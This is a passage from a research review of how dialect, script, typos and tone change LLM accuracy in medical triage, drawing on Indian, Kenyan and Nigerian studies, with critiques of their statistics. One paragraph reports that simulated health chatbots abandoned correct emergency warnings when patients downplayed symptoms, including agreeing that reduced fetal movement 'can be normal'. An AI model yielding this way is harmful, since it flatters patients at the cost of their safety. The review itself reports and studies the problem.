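All 30 comparisons show a loss. Khullar and colleagues give the largest gap as 24 points, but it is 26 by their own scores, for Qwen3 in Kannada. The overall losses are smaller than most of the figures in the table, probably because much of the romanised text is in Hindi, where the models lost least.

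The evidence for an overall loss is much stronger than any for Pidgin. The appendix also reports the share of labels each model got right. GPT-4o got 74.3% right in native script and 67.6% in Latin letters, a drop of 6.7 points with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 10. Claude fell by 8.0 points, from 79.1% to 71.1%.

The figures for single languages are less reliable. GPT-4o lost 16.1 points in Marathi in the main comparison but only 3.7 in the baseline used to test remedies, where the instruction was probably worded differently. The models tested are also more than a year old, and none was released in 2026.

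Some of this loss could come from differences in what the women asked, because the real messages in the two scripts aren't matched. But the models also lost 5.4 points on romanised versions of the translated HealthBench questions, where the questions were the same in both scripts. Some of the loss remained even on questions the models had apparently understood in both scripts. GPT-4o's romanised spelling is probably more regular than that of someone typing in a hurry, so 5.4 points may underestimate the effect of script alone.

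The models did better on romanised messages that included some English. The top five averaged an F1 of 80.3 on these, against 70.4 on messages entirely in a romanised Indian language. Models can reliably recognise an English word like "pregnant" or "vaccine". But the two groups of messages may also differ in other ways. If the messages with some English were mostly in Hindi, for instance, that alone would raise their score.

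### Which mistakes became more common

A drop in weighted F1 doesn't show whether patients are in more danger. In the paper's error table, models recognised almost the same share of emergencies in native script (66.8%) as in Latin letters (65.4%). But the share of routine messages they labelled "insufficient information" almost doubled, from 12.8% to 25.2%. Among the five best models, the average share rose from 7.0% to 13.5%.

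The vaccine question above was one of these errors. Claude translated it correctly, noted that it contained no symptoms, and labelled it "insufficient information" instead of non-emergency. GPT-4o made the same error on a woman's question in romanised Hindi about what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. It correctly labelled the English message "8month pregnancy tips", which contains even less information.

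The stable average for emergencies conceals large differences between languages. This is GPT-4o's emergency recall in the baseline for the test of remedies:

| | Hindi | Punjabi | Nepali | Telugu | Marathi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | 75% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 39% | 50% |
| Latin letters | 70% | 67% | 66% | 58% | 52% | 61% |

Recall fell by 5 to 13 points in four languages and rose by 11 to 14 in the other two. Some of this variation must be noise, because there were few emergencies in each language (the Nepali percentages are consistent with a total of 41 romanised emergency messages). But the average should not reassure a Punjabi-speaking woman much, because the results for Marathi and Kannada raise it.

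Recall was low in both scripts, which is a more serious problem. GPT-4o failed to flag a fifth of Punjabi emergencies and more than half of Marathi ones when women wrote in the native script. The paper reports that the top five models missed only 6.5% of emergencies in native script and 7.7% in Latin letters, but those figures can't include every emergency that a model failed to label as one. They probably count only those labelled "non-emergency", in which case the models labelled most of the other missed emergencies "insufficient information".

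The effect of a label depends on how the service handles it. If the model labels an emergency "non-emergency", the woman may receive a standard reply or wait behind hundreds of other people, and nobody has a reason to look at her message again. The label "insufficient information" is safer if the service then sends the message to a nurse at once. If the service automatically asks for more detail instead, a woman who is bleeding has to type again, in the same spelling that caused the problem the first time, and she may give up.

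For a routine question, the same label mostly delays the answer, but enough of these errors could also keep nurses busy with questions about vaccines and delay their response to emergencies. PROMPTS is a Kenyan text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, a 2025 trial of the service, reports that it answers roughly 86% of messages automatically, so staff would handle about 140 of every 1,000. Suppose that 850 of the 1,000 are routine and that the share of those labelled "insufficient information" rises from 12.8% to 25.2%, as in the Indian data. Staff would then have about 105 more messages to read, which would increase their workload by three-quarters.

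### Where the two million errors come from

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million excess errors at their partner organisation. The calculation is short:

> 41 million people × 56% who write in Latin letters ≈ 23 million
>
> 23 million × 8.5% average loss ≈ 1.95 million errors

The calculation assumes that everyone the organisation reaches sends exactly one message. Someone who never writes can't receive a wrong label, and someone who writes ten times could receive several. The 56% comes from the study's sample, where 1,774 of 3,153 messages were romanised, and the share among all the service's users may differ. The calculation also assumes that the romanised messages would have been as easy to label as the others if the women had written them in native script, and that no one corrects the model's labels.

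Treating 8.5% as a share of messages is also questionable, because F1 isn't an error rate. Using the drops in plain accuracy given above instead would give about 1.5 million errors for GPT-4o and 1.8 million for Claude, so the estimate changes less than one might expect.

If each of the 23 million people sends one message and one message in ten is an emergency, which is only a guess, there would be 2.3 million emergencies. Models would miss about 764,000 of them in native script, where recall is 66.8%, and about 796,000 in Latin letters, where it is 65.4%. The change of script would therefore account for about 32,000 missed emergencies. The estimate, which is easy to misread as 2 million women in danger, exaggerates the danger that Latin letters add and draws attention away from the much larger number of emergencies that the models miss in any script.

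### Real messages from African services

PROMPTS, run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health, is the African service with the most published information about its triage. According to Jacaranda's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023), the service received 4,000 to 5,000 medical questions a day in English, Swahili, other Kenyan languages and Sheng, an urban slang that mixes Swahili and English. More than 85% were general questions about pregnancy. If staff answered messages in the order they arrived, a woman reporting heavy bleeding would wait behind every general question sent before hers. With triage, staff respond to high-priority cases within a minute, according to the 2025 trial.

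*A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues) describes how the system worked in 2023. A model sorted each message into one of 58 topics, such as bleeding or back pain. If its confidence was above 75%, the woman got the standard reply for that topic and was asked whether it had helped. A "yes" closed the case, while any other reply, or no reply, alerted the helpdesk.

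The new model had a weighted F1 of 77.4 on staff-labelled messages. The previous system, which translated messages into English with Google Translate and used a classifier trained only on English, scored 67.1. In a two-week trial with 5,323 incoming messages, women also said "yes" more often to the new system's replies on several topics, including jaundice in babies.

But a mother's "yes" means only that she is satisfied, and she may not be able to tell that the answer was wrong. If the model mistakes a danger sign for a harmless complaint and the standard reply reassures her, her "yes" closes the case before a nurse has seen it. The comparison by topic doesn't show how often this might happen, because it gives precision (78% for bleeding, up from 60%) but not recall, which is needed to work out how many messages about bleeding ended up under another topic.

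Ngao and colleagues did measure recall, and the results were poor. Nurses had labelled 11,129 messages, 21% of them as urgent. The best model found 45% of the urgent messages, and half of the messages it flagged weren't urgent. The nurses had used the earlier conversation to choose the labels. Giving the model the nurse's previous message and training it further on such exchanges raised recall from 34% to 45%. The study used multilingual BERT, a much smaller and older kind of model than those in *Script Gap*, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. They do suggest that testing on isolated messages leaves out information that both people and models need.

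Neither Kenyan study reports accuracy by language, so they don't show whether women who write in Swahili or Luo get worse triage than women who write in English. PROMPTS has also changed since those studies. The Agency Fund's *Jacaranda Health* describes a helpdesk that runs on a customised large language model called UlizaMama, with nurses taking over when it detects a risk. IDRC's *Scaling health care access pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence* reports that the service now works in English and seven African languages, but there seems to be no published comparison of its accuracy across them. Veeva's *Leveraging interactive text messaging to monitor and support maternal health in Kenya* describes another trial, designed to test automatic detection of urgent messages, including those in Swahili and Luo, but its results don't seem to have been published.

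There is even less evidence for Nigeria. HelpMum, a maternal-health organisation, trained two models partly on anonymised conversations from its own chatbot. But in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026), Nigerian physicians evaluated the models' answers to prepared banks of questions. HelpMum's conversation logs would be a natural source for a Nigerian version of *Script Gap*, if its users agreed and the organisation removed identifying details.

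Even a test on real messages can miss what happens later in a conversation. Mittal and colleagues tested health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, in versions built on MedGemma, ChatGPT or Claude. Another language model played the patients, in conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but often backed down when the patient played down the symptoms. One agreed that reduced movement of the baby at 32 weeks "can be normal" after the patient suggested that babies sleep a lot. It isn't known how often real patients would get the same response, because the patients were simulated and the team includes staff of the company that developed the test and of organisations connected with the chatbots. But a frightened woman who can't afford a hospital visit may well argue this way, and a test that scored only the first reply would count the chatbot's answer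 as correct.

### Does the result apply to Pidgin?

The Indian study can't provide an estimate for Nigerian Pidgin because its main comparison is between two scripts, and Pidgin is normally written in only one. Models are trained on much more Hindi in its own script than in Latin letters. The five models in the table generally did about as well in native-script Indian languages as in English, so most of the loss seems to come from how women wrote the language and not from the language itself. A study of Pidgin couldn't separate these two causes as clearly, because Pidgin has no better-documented written form to compare against.

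Spelling is also irregular in Pidgin and Yoruba messages. A Pidgin speaker may write *e no fit drink* or *e nor fit drink*, just as a Hindi speaker may write *kab* or *kb*. Yoruba is a closer parallel to Hindi, because its standard spelling uses tone marks and dots under letters that people often leave out when typing on a phone. Tests that use carefully marked Yoruba could therefore overstate how well a model will read the messages a clinic receives.

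The better results on messages that included English are a reason to expect smaller losses in Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English. However, an English word usually keeps its English meaning in romanised Hindi but may not in Pidgin, as with *fit*. Researchers could measure the effect of spelling directly by giving a model the same Pidgin cases in several spellings that native speakers use. If the answers changed about as often between two Pidgin spellings as between Pidgin and standard English, much of the apparent language gap would be due to spelling.

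## Do dialect and informal style change medical answers within English?

Changes of style within English can alter a model's medical advice, and models answer fewer questions correctly in African American English than in standard English. It is less clear which features of the writing matter most, or whether patients usually get less care as a result. Several models from 2026 gave accurate facts however people worded a question, but their answers were slightly less complete when people used plain, non-technical words.

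### Three differences in one message

A message in Pidgin or dialect can differ from a textbook case in its grammar and vocabulary, in how carefully the patient typed it, and in what it reveals about the patient. Researchers can vary these separately. The mother of the feverish four-year-old might type in a hurry, in English that is otherwise standard:

> my son is 4. hes had a fever since sunday. he vomted twice this mornin and now he cant drink anythng

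Or she might type carefully and mention where she works:

> I sell cloth in Warri. My son is four. He has had a fever since Sunday. He vomited twice this morning, and now he can't drink anything.

The typing errors shouldn't change a model's advice, but a mention of Warri, Nigeria, reasonably could, because malaria is common there. Pidgin also hints at where the patient lives, so a different answer in Pidgin isn't always a mistake. A fair test would state the patient's location in every version.

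### Typos, tone and gender in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered typing, tone and gender in patients' messages, one at a time. They used 61 invented cancer cases, each with a patient message, and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing conditions specific to one sex. Each message had nine altered versions. In the "colourful" one, for example, a patient writes "Oh god, I've developed a rash on my arms and legs". The typing changes included stray spaces and random typos in 3% of characters.

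GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered as doctors. Each answered every message three times at temperature 0.7. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer advised managing at home, visiting a clinic, or having a test or using another medical resource. The team subtracted the background rate at which advice changed between runs of the same message.

The table shows the results for advice on managing at home, in percentage points above the background rate. The last column includes only changes that were wrong according to clinicians' answers.

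| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to self-care | Wrongly changed to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
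| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Every figure except the 1.0 for typos is statistically significant by the team's test. The published averages are 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 points, but the nine rows average 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6.

Colourful language had the largest effect here, but the ranking changed when the team repeated the test at temperature 0. Swapping the patient's gender then had the largest effect, and colourful language had little. The published table for that repeat is also hard to interpret, because it lists a 24% rate of change for unaltered messages, while the accompanying text is written as if that rate were zero. The rate rises to 32.5% when gender is swapped, 25.5% with colourful language and 24.2% with capitals. The experiment therefore can't establish whether tone, typing or gender matters most.

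### Did the models send more patients home?

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the models made 7 to 9 percent more self-management suggestions. In the paper, that figure is the rise in advice that changed in either direction. After the rewrite, the models told some patients to seek care whom they had previously told to stay at home, and these changes offset some or all of the changes from seeking care to staying at home.

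If the first two columns of the table are both shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions suggest, they give a rough estimate of the net effect on self-care advice. Colourful language increased the share of advice that changed by 12.9 points. Of these, 6.5 points were towards self-care and the other 6.4 were away from it, so the total amount of self-care advice hardly moved. Lower case produced a net rise in self-care advice of about 4 points, and typos a net fall of about 5. Across all nine text changes, the shifts towards and away from self-care almost exactly cancel out.

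Advice to visit a clinic did become less common, with an average net fall of about 4 points by the same calculation. The evidence of reduced care therefore comes from this question, not from the self-care figures that received most attention. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that they set out to show that advice changes, not that it reliably changes in one direction.

They also found that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, as they partly did for the hypothetical model B. Accuracy also counts an unnecessary clinic visit and a missed emergency as equal errors.

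Diagnosis suffered more clearly. The team used 1,333 cases, mostly from medical examination questions, and made seven of the nine changes, leaving out the two tones because a clinician and not a patient had written the cases. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient to turn each case into a conversation. The average fall in accuracy was similar in all four formats:

| Format | Fall in diagnostic accuracy |
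|---|---|
| Original written case | 7.5 points |
| Conversation with one question | 6.9 points |
| Longer conversation | 7.6 points |
| Summary of the longer conversation | 7.2 points |

Accuracy fell substantially, and by as much on the written cases as in the longer conversations. These figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion, which MIT News repeats, that conversation amplifies the problem.

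Such different changes, though, lowered scores by oddly similar amounts. On the written cases, swapping the patient's gender lowered them by 7.7 points, typing in capitals by 8.0 and adding typos by 7.0. The models may be equally sensitive to all of these changes, but an unnoticed difference in how the team processed the original and altered cases could also produce a uniform drop. Putting unaltered text through the same processing as a control would help to distinguish these explanations.

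### Were women treated differently?

When the team inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Most of the other changes also affected advice about clinic visits more for women, who were more often wrongly told they didn't need a visit. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but more women were wrongly told to look after themselves.

These comparisons don't isolate gender, because the women and men had different illnesses. Swapping the patient's gender and keeping the rest of the case the same is a better test, but the swap can sometimes change the correct medical answer. In one of the Reddit posts, someone asks when a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters would need medicine to prevent strokes. Doctors have often counted female sex when estimating stroke risk.

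The team also removed gender from the messages and asked the models to guess it. The models were right at most 60% of the time, not much better than chance, yet their advice still differed between patients they guessed were women and those they guessed were men. Gourabathina and colleagues see this as a sign that a model's perception of a patient influences its advice. But the patient's complaint may instead have influenced the guess. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it guessed were women, perhaps because it associated milder complaints with women. Telling a model the patient's gender, and changing nothing else, would help distinguish between these explanations.

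Similarly, a model that gives a Pidgin speaker worse advice may have misunderstood the words or made an assumption about the person. Adding "the patient speaks Nigerian Pidgin" to a standard English case would test for such an assumption, because the model would have no Pidgin to misunderstand.

### Do people change their minds less than models?

A doctor might also react differently to a frightened patient and a calm one, so *MedPerturb*, by Gourabathina and colleagues, compared models with medical students. The tone and gender tests used 50 cancer cases and 50 Reddit questions, each in five versions. Three students read every text and answered the same yes-or-no questions as the models, which were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama and a larger Palmyra-Med.

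The paper concludes that tone and gender influence models more than people. Its evidence is a measure called mutual information, which captures how much the answer to the original text tells you about the answer to the altered one:

> MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here *a* is the answer to the original, *b* is the answer to the altered version, and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no. A higher value is meant to indicate more stable decisions, but it also depends on how varied the answers are. If almost all of a model's answers are "no", the value is low however consistent the model is, because the first answer adds very little information about the second.

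Suppose a model recommends self-care for 2 patients in 100 and never changes an answer. Its mutual information is only 0.14 bits. If a student recommends self-care for half the patients and changes 10% of the answers, equally in each direction, the student's mutual information is 0.53 bits. By this measure, the student looks almost four times as stable as the model, despite changing more answers.

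This problem is likely to affect the self-care and testing results badly, because the models recommended self-care for almost nobody and tests for almost everyone. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the gap in mutual information, and the models' repetitive answers alone could produce a low score.

Other figures in *MedPerturb* suggest that the students' answers changed a great deal. The majority of students and the majority of models agreed about self-care in 38% of the original cancer cases and 94% of the colourful versions. Three of the four models recommended self-care for almost none of the cancer patients, so the models' majority answer must nearly always have been "no". The students' majority therefore seems to have recommended self-care in about 31 of the 50 original cases and only about three of the colourful versions.

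The students had some reason to react, because these rewrites added information as well as changing the tone. In the original of one case, a woman having chemotherapy writes that she almost passed out and asks what might help. In the colourful version, she adds that she is seriously worried and asks, "should I be heading to the emergency room, pronto?" In the uncertain version, she suggests that it might be nothing and mentions low blood pressure as a possible cause. On average, these rewrites were 45% to 62% longer than the originals, whereas those in *The Medium is the Message* were 4% to 15% longer.

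A direct count of changed answers would be a better comparison. The paper gives one for another part of the study, in which GPT-4 turned written cases into conversations and summaries and the students changed their recommendations about 20% more than the models did. After reading the AI-written versions, the students recommended more self-care and fewer tests, perhaps because these versions left out or played down something important.

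MIT News reports that follow-up work found the changes in patients' messages don't affect human clinicians' accuracy. That work was apparently *MedPerturb*, which compared decisions but did not measure whether they were correct. Experienced clinicians may be steadier than models, but the published results don't establish this, and they show that the way someone writes can sway people too.

### African American English

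African American English has its own grammar, so researchers can use it to test dialect without typing errors. In "he be working", for instance, *be* marks a habitual action. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert two sets of questions from standard English into African American English. One set had 2,850 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the other had 1,333 logic problems. Their instructions to the model covered 11 grammatical features, and they left out spellings that only imitate pronunciation.

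All seven models did worse in African American English, in every group of questions. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points.

| Model | Science and technology | Social science | Humanities | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 6.5 |
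| Gemma 2 9B | 9.0 | 15.3 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.8 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 6.7 |

The average drop was about 11 percentage points in social science and 10 in the humanities. The paper's text gives 15.5% and 18.2%, which overstate the loss if read as percentage points.

The models were also less consistent in African American English. When the team put 100 of the questions to GPT-4 ten times each, its answers varied more from one attempt to the next than they did in standard English, and it averaged 76% instead of 88%.

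These drops are much larger than the small differences that Coggins and colleagues found on 100 short factual questions. With longer questions, the model is more likely to misread something, but the converter is also more likely to change the meaning. Speakers of the dialect rated converted sentences at about 8 out of 10 for realism. When the team converted the questions back to standard English, it reported 93.7% "semantic equivalence" with the originals. If that means about six questions in 100 changed in meaning, conversion errors could explain a good part of the smaller drops, though probably not all of a 14-point one.

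MMLU includes medical subjects such as clinical knowledge and professional medicine, but the main results don't report them separately. Calculating a medical score from the individual answers would be an easy first check. Until someone does this, the closest medical evidence on varieties of English comes from the 20 cases in Yoruba-inflected English and from Singh and colleagues' larger test of English styles.

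The models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in African American English. On the Flesch scale, where a higher score means easier reading, GPT-4's explanations rose from 40.5 to 48.5 and Gemma's from 51.6 to 62.8. That is roughly the difference between university-level text and text for the last years of school. Zhou and colleagues treat this mainly as a sign of bias, but simpler language could help patients if the explanation still contains everything they need.

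### Correct answers with something missing

*MIRA*, Xu and colleagues' test of English and Chinese questions, examined whether that information survives, using more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. The team treated less technical and structured wording as a sign of low health literacy. For example, one question asks about "age restrictions" for the "9-valent human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine". Its plainest version asks "What ages can people get the 9-type HPV shot" and how the shot protects the body.

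The models almost never refused a question or buried the answer in disclaimers. Two medically trained people checked the facts in 230 answers and found no errors, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 1.6% for the true error rate. The wording therefore appeared to make no difference to accuracy.

The answers did vary in completeness. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored how much important content each answer had lost, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (everything). An answer scored 3 if, for example, it replaced a specific threshold or next step with a vague phrase. Plain, less technical wording worsened the score for all five models, by an average of 0.117 points. Informal wording alone had essentially no effect (−0.003).

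Plain wording had a small effect, equivalent to about one answer in nine losing a full point. The choice of model mattered far more, with DeepSeek averaging 2.16 and Llama 2.95. Mentioning an authority, as in "According to ADA guidelines", worsened English answers by 0.116 points, about as much as plain wording did, but did not worsen Chinese answers.

Some of the loss may also come from vaguer wording in the plain questions. One technical version asks about the Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 scale by name, while a plain version asks about "the 7-question scale used to measure ongoing anxiety", so the model first has to work out which questionnaire the person means. If it chooses a different one or answers in general terms, it loses marks for leaving out details the person never clearly asked for. Patients do write like this, so the problem is real, but a short follow-up question from the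 model might solve it better than a longer answer.

Writing in Chinese didn't consistently make answers worse. When the wording was formal and technical, answers from four of the five models scored 0.08 to 0.34 points higher for completeness in Chinese than in English, while Llama's scored 0.11 lower. But a great deal of Chinese text is available for training, so these results are weak evidence of how the same models would perform in Hausa or Pidgin.

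Models that left out more on the test questions also tended to leave out more on the real posts that Xu and colleagues collected, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on the main measure. This supports using the test to compare models, but it doesn't confirm the effect of plain wording, because it compared models, not people who write in different ways.

An omission matters most when it changes what a patient does. Suppose the feverish boy's mother asks for advice, and a model replies that fever is common in children, that most fevers pass within a few days, and that she should offer small sips of water. A reviewer checking facts could find no errors in this answer, even though it doesn't tell her that he should be seen urgently, the one thing she needs to know. A scoring system would catch the omission only if it listed that warning as required.

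*MIRA* did use such lists, but all 60 of its questions were about low-risk topics like vaccines and screening, so it can't show whether plain wording makes a model more likely to omit an urgent warning. Researchers could test this by applying the same design to questions about emergencies, including versions in Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English.

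## Why do models lose accuracy when only the wording changes?

Scarce training text is the best-supported explanation for the loss of accuracy in African languages, but it can't explain why models perform as well as they do in Pidgin. The way models split words into pieces may also reduce accuracy. Models sometimes interpret a message correctly but still make the wrong decision, which seems to cause part of the loss on Indian languages typed in Latin letters. No study seems to have separated these causes for medical questions in Pidgin.

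### How much text do models learn from?

A model learns a language from examples, so it is more likely to misread a phrase that was rare in its training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on text that was more than 92% English, according to Yang and colleagues. Developers publish less about newer models' training text, so researchers look at public collections of text instead.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined two such collections. FineWeb2 contains over 4 billion web documents in languages other than English. All African languages together make up less than 0.5% of it, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles, of which just over 10% are in English and less than 5% are in its 53 African languages combined. Of those 53, Egyptian Arabic and Afrikaans have the most articles.

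Afolabi and colleagues count about 1,600 articles in the Pidgin Wikipedia, or one for roughly every 4,000 in English. Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba have more, but all four languages have 10 to 1,000 times fewer articles than better-resourced languages with as many speakers.

Medical text in these languages is probably even scarcer than general text. A model could learn a fair amount of Hausa from news and encyclopaedia articles even if its training data contains hardly any Hausa descriptions of a sick child.

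Models tend to do better in languages with more text. Azime and colleagues ranked 14 African languages by how much text each has in FineWeb2 and by how well GPT-4o performed in it. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly, was 0.85 for sorting sentences by topic and 0.64 for translation. With only 14 languages, the true correlation for translation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Some scores may also be misleading, since the team attributes Yoruba's poor translation result to known problems with the test.

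### Missing language or missing facts?

When text is scarce, a model might not understand a question in Yoruba, or it might never have learned the answer in any language. Afolabi and colleagues designed *NaijaFacts* to distinguish these two failures by asking the same 100 questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight models.

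| Language of the question | About Britain | About the US | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 50.2 | 20.1 |
| Pidgin | 44.9 | 44.2 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.2 | 35.1 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 34.2 | 33.5 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 27.5 | 26.6 | 11.2 |

The British and American questions show the effect of language more clearly, because models could answer few of the Nigerian questions in any language. Accuracy on the British and American questions fell from about half in English to just over a quarter in Yoruba, so models must have failed to produce many facts in Yoruba that they could produce in English.

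The size of this loss depended heavily on the model. Averaged over the four Nigerian languages, scores on the British and American questions changed by −6 to +3 points for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points, about two-thirds of their English scores.

Writing answers in a Nigerian language was evidently not the models' main difficulty. When the team left the questions in their original Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English, accuracy rose by 0.5 points in Pidgin and 1.9 in Yoruba, and fell by 0.2 in Igbo and 0.9 in Hausa. Such small changes are unsurprising because most of the answers were numbers.

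A model can fail on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba because it has trouble reading the question, so Afolabi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it lacks the knowledge. When asked in English for the age range of the women interviewed in a national health survey (15 to 49), all eight models answered correctly, but only seven did in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yoruba. Four models therefore had the answer and still got it wrong in Yoruba. The team also limited its test of English answers to the Nigerian questions, where the models had little knowledge to recover. The British and American questions would give a better test.

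Pidgin is an exception to the pattern that models do better in languages with more text. It has the fewest Wikipedia articles of the four Nigerian languages, but models lost only 4 to 6 points in Pidgin on the British and American questions, compared with 14 to 15 in Hausa. Besides Pidgin's closeness to English, part of the reason may be that Pidgin text is undercounted. FineWeb2's figures depend on a program that detects the language of each page, which could easily file Pidgin pages under English.

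Models seem to have read most of the Pidgin questions in *NaijaFacts* correctly, so the drops of 15 and 30 points in Gabriel and Yusuf's clinical cases may not mean that models can't read Pidgin. But the *NaijaFacts* questions may have been easier to read than a patient's message. The question about the survey begins "Wetin be di age range wey dem use for all Naija wumen", and a model that recognised only "age range" and the name of the survey could probably answer it. In *e no fit drink*, the danger sign depends on the words *no fit*, and a model that ignored them would conclude that the child is drinking.

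Common medical questions are probably more like the British and American questions than the Nigerian ones, in that models already know much of the material in English. Models therefore have a lot of medical knowledge that they could fail to use when the wording is unfamiliar.

### How models cut words into pieces

Before text reaches a model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. Most developers build the list of possible tokens with byte-pair encoding or a similar method. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters or bytes and searches a large body of text for the two neighbouring tokens that most often occur together. It joins them into a new token and repeats the search until the list reaches a set length (about 200,000 for GPT-5's tokeniser). If that body of text is mostly English, common English words end up as single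 tokens, while words from other languages remain in fragments.

A tokeniser might, for example, keep "anything" whole but split the Pidgin *anytin* into "any" and "tin". The model would then have to learn, from far fewer examples, that the two pieces together mean "anything". A typing error can have the same effect on an English word.

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted how many pieces tokenisers split each word into, using the same sentences in English and 19 African languages. GPT-5's tokeniser split English words into an average of 1.22 pieces, Hausa words into 1.64, Igbo words into 1.73 and Yoruba words into 2.26. The main comparison leaves out Pidgin because the sentences have no Pidgin translation.

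If these extra pieces were the main cause of errors, accuracy should fall as the number of pieces rises. GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-20B split ordinary text the same way, so their exam scores from GlobMed-Bench are a rough test of this.

| Language | Pieces per word | GPT-5, % correct | gpt-oss-20B, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 87 | 76 |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 57 | 29 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 87 | 69 |
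| Yoruba | 2.26 | 73 | 62 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 82 | 68 |

Among the African languages, the pattern is almost the reverse of the prediction. The tokeniser splits Wolof and Swahili words into about the same number of pieces, yet GPT-5 scored 30 points lower in Wolof. Of the four languages, Zulu has the most pieces per word but the second-highest scores. Somide measured general text rather than medical questions, so the counts for these questions would differ, but probably not by enough to explain the Wolof scores.

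Counting pieces per word also exaggerates the burden for languages with long words. The Zulu for "I love you" is a single word, *ngiyakuthanda*. If a tokeniser cut it into three pieces, Zulu would have three pieces per word and English one, even though each sentence has three pieces in total. Somide treats the ratio between languages as how many times more pieces one needs to express the same meaning, which is accurate only if both use the same number of words. Dividing one language's total pieces by the other's for matching sentences would avoid the problem.

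*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, did find the expected link between accuracy and the number of pieces per word. It tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, covering five school and university subjects, and fitted a line relating accuracy to pieces per word for each model and subject. All 50 lines sloped downwards. Of these slopes, 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 points lower for each additional piece per word.

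The 50 lines all come from the same languages, so they are not independent evidence. Lundin and colleagues also point out that they can't separate the effect of tokenisation from that of scarce training text. A tokeniser splits a language's words into many small pieces because the text used to build it contained little of that language, and the model's training text usually contained little of it too.

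Their results include two models that share a tokeniser, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. V3 scored 34 points lower in the African languages than in English, while R1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before answering, scored 23 points lower. A model can therefore recover about a third of the loss without changing how it splits words. To isolate the effect of tokenisation, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models on the same text with different tokenisers, which is affordable for small models.

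Text split into more pieces also takes longer to process and write. GPT-5's tokeniser splits Hausa into about 1.35 times as many pieces per word as English, and the tokeniser for Google's Gemma 4 splits it into about 1.5 times as many. MedGemma 4B, from the same family as Gemma 4, timed out on most of the Hausa medical questions. A slowdown of this size could explain the timeouts only if the model had already come close to the time limit in English.

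### Understanding a message but mislabelling it

The explanations so far assume that the model misreads the question or can't connect it with what it knows. In their study of Indian languages, Khullar and colleagues looked for cases where the model understands a message but still gives it the wrong triage label. They had Qwen3-32B label romanised messages and write out its reasoning in English. GPT-5.1 then compared this reasoning with the original message and judged whether Qwen had understood the message, regardless of the label.

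The table covers only romanised messages that Qwen labelled wrongly. The last column gives results for the HealthBench questions that GPT-4o had translated.

| Language | Errors on real messages | Understood but mislabelled | Misunderstood | Misunderstood, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 234 | 73% | 27% | 8% |
| Punjabi | 73 | 47% | 53% | 18% |
| Marathi | 62 | 39% | 61% | 34% |
| Nepali | 32 | 34% | 66% | 39% |
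| Telugu | 153 | 26% | 74% | 69% |
| Kannada | 103 | 19% | 81% | 70% |

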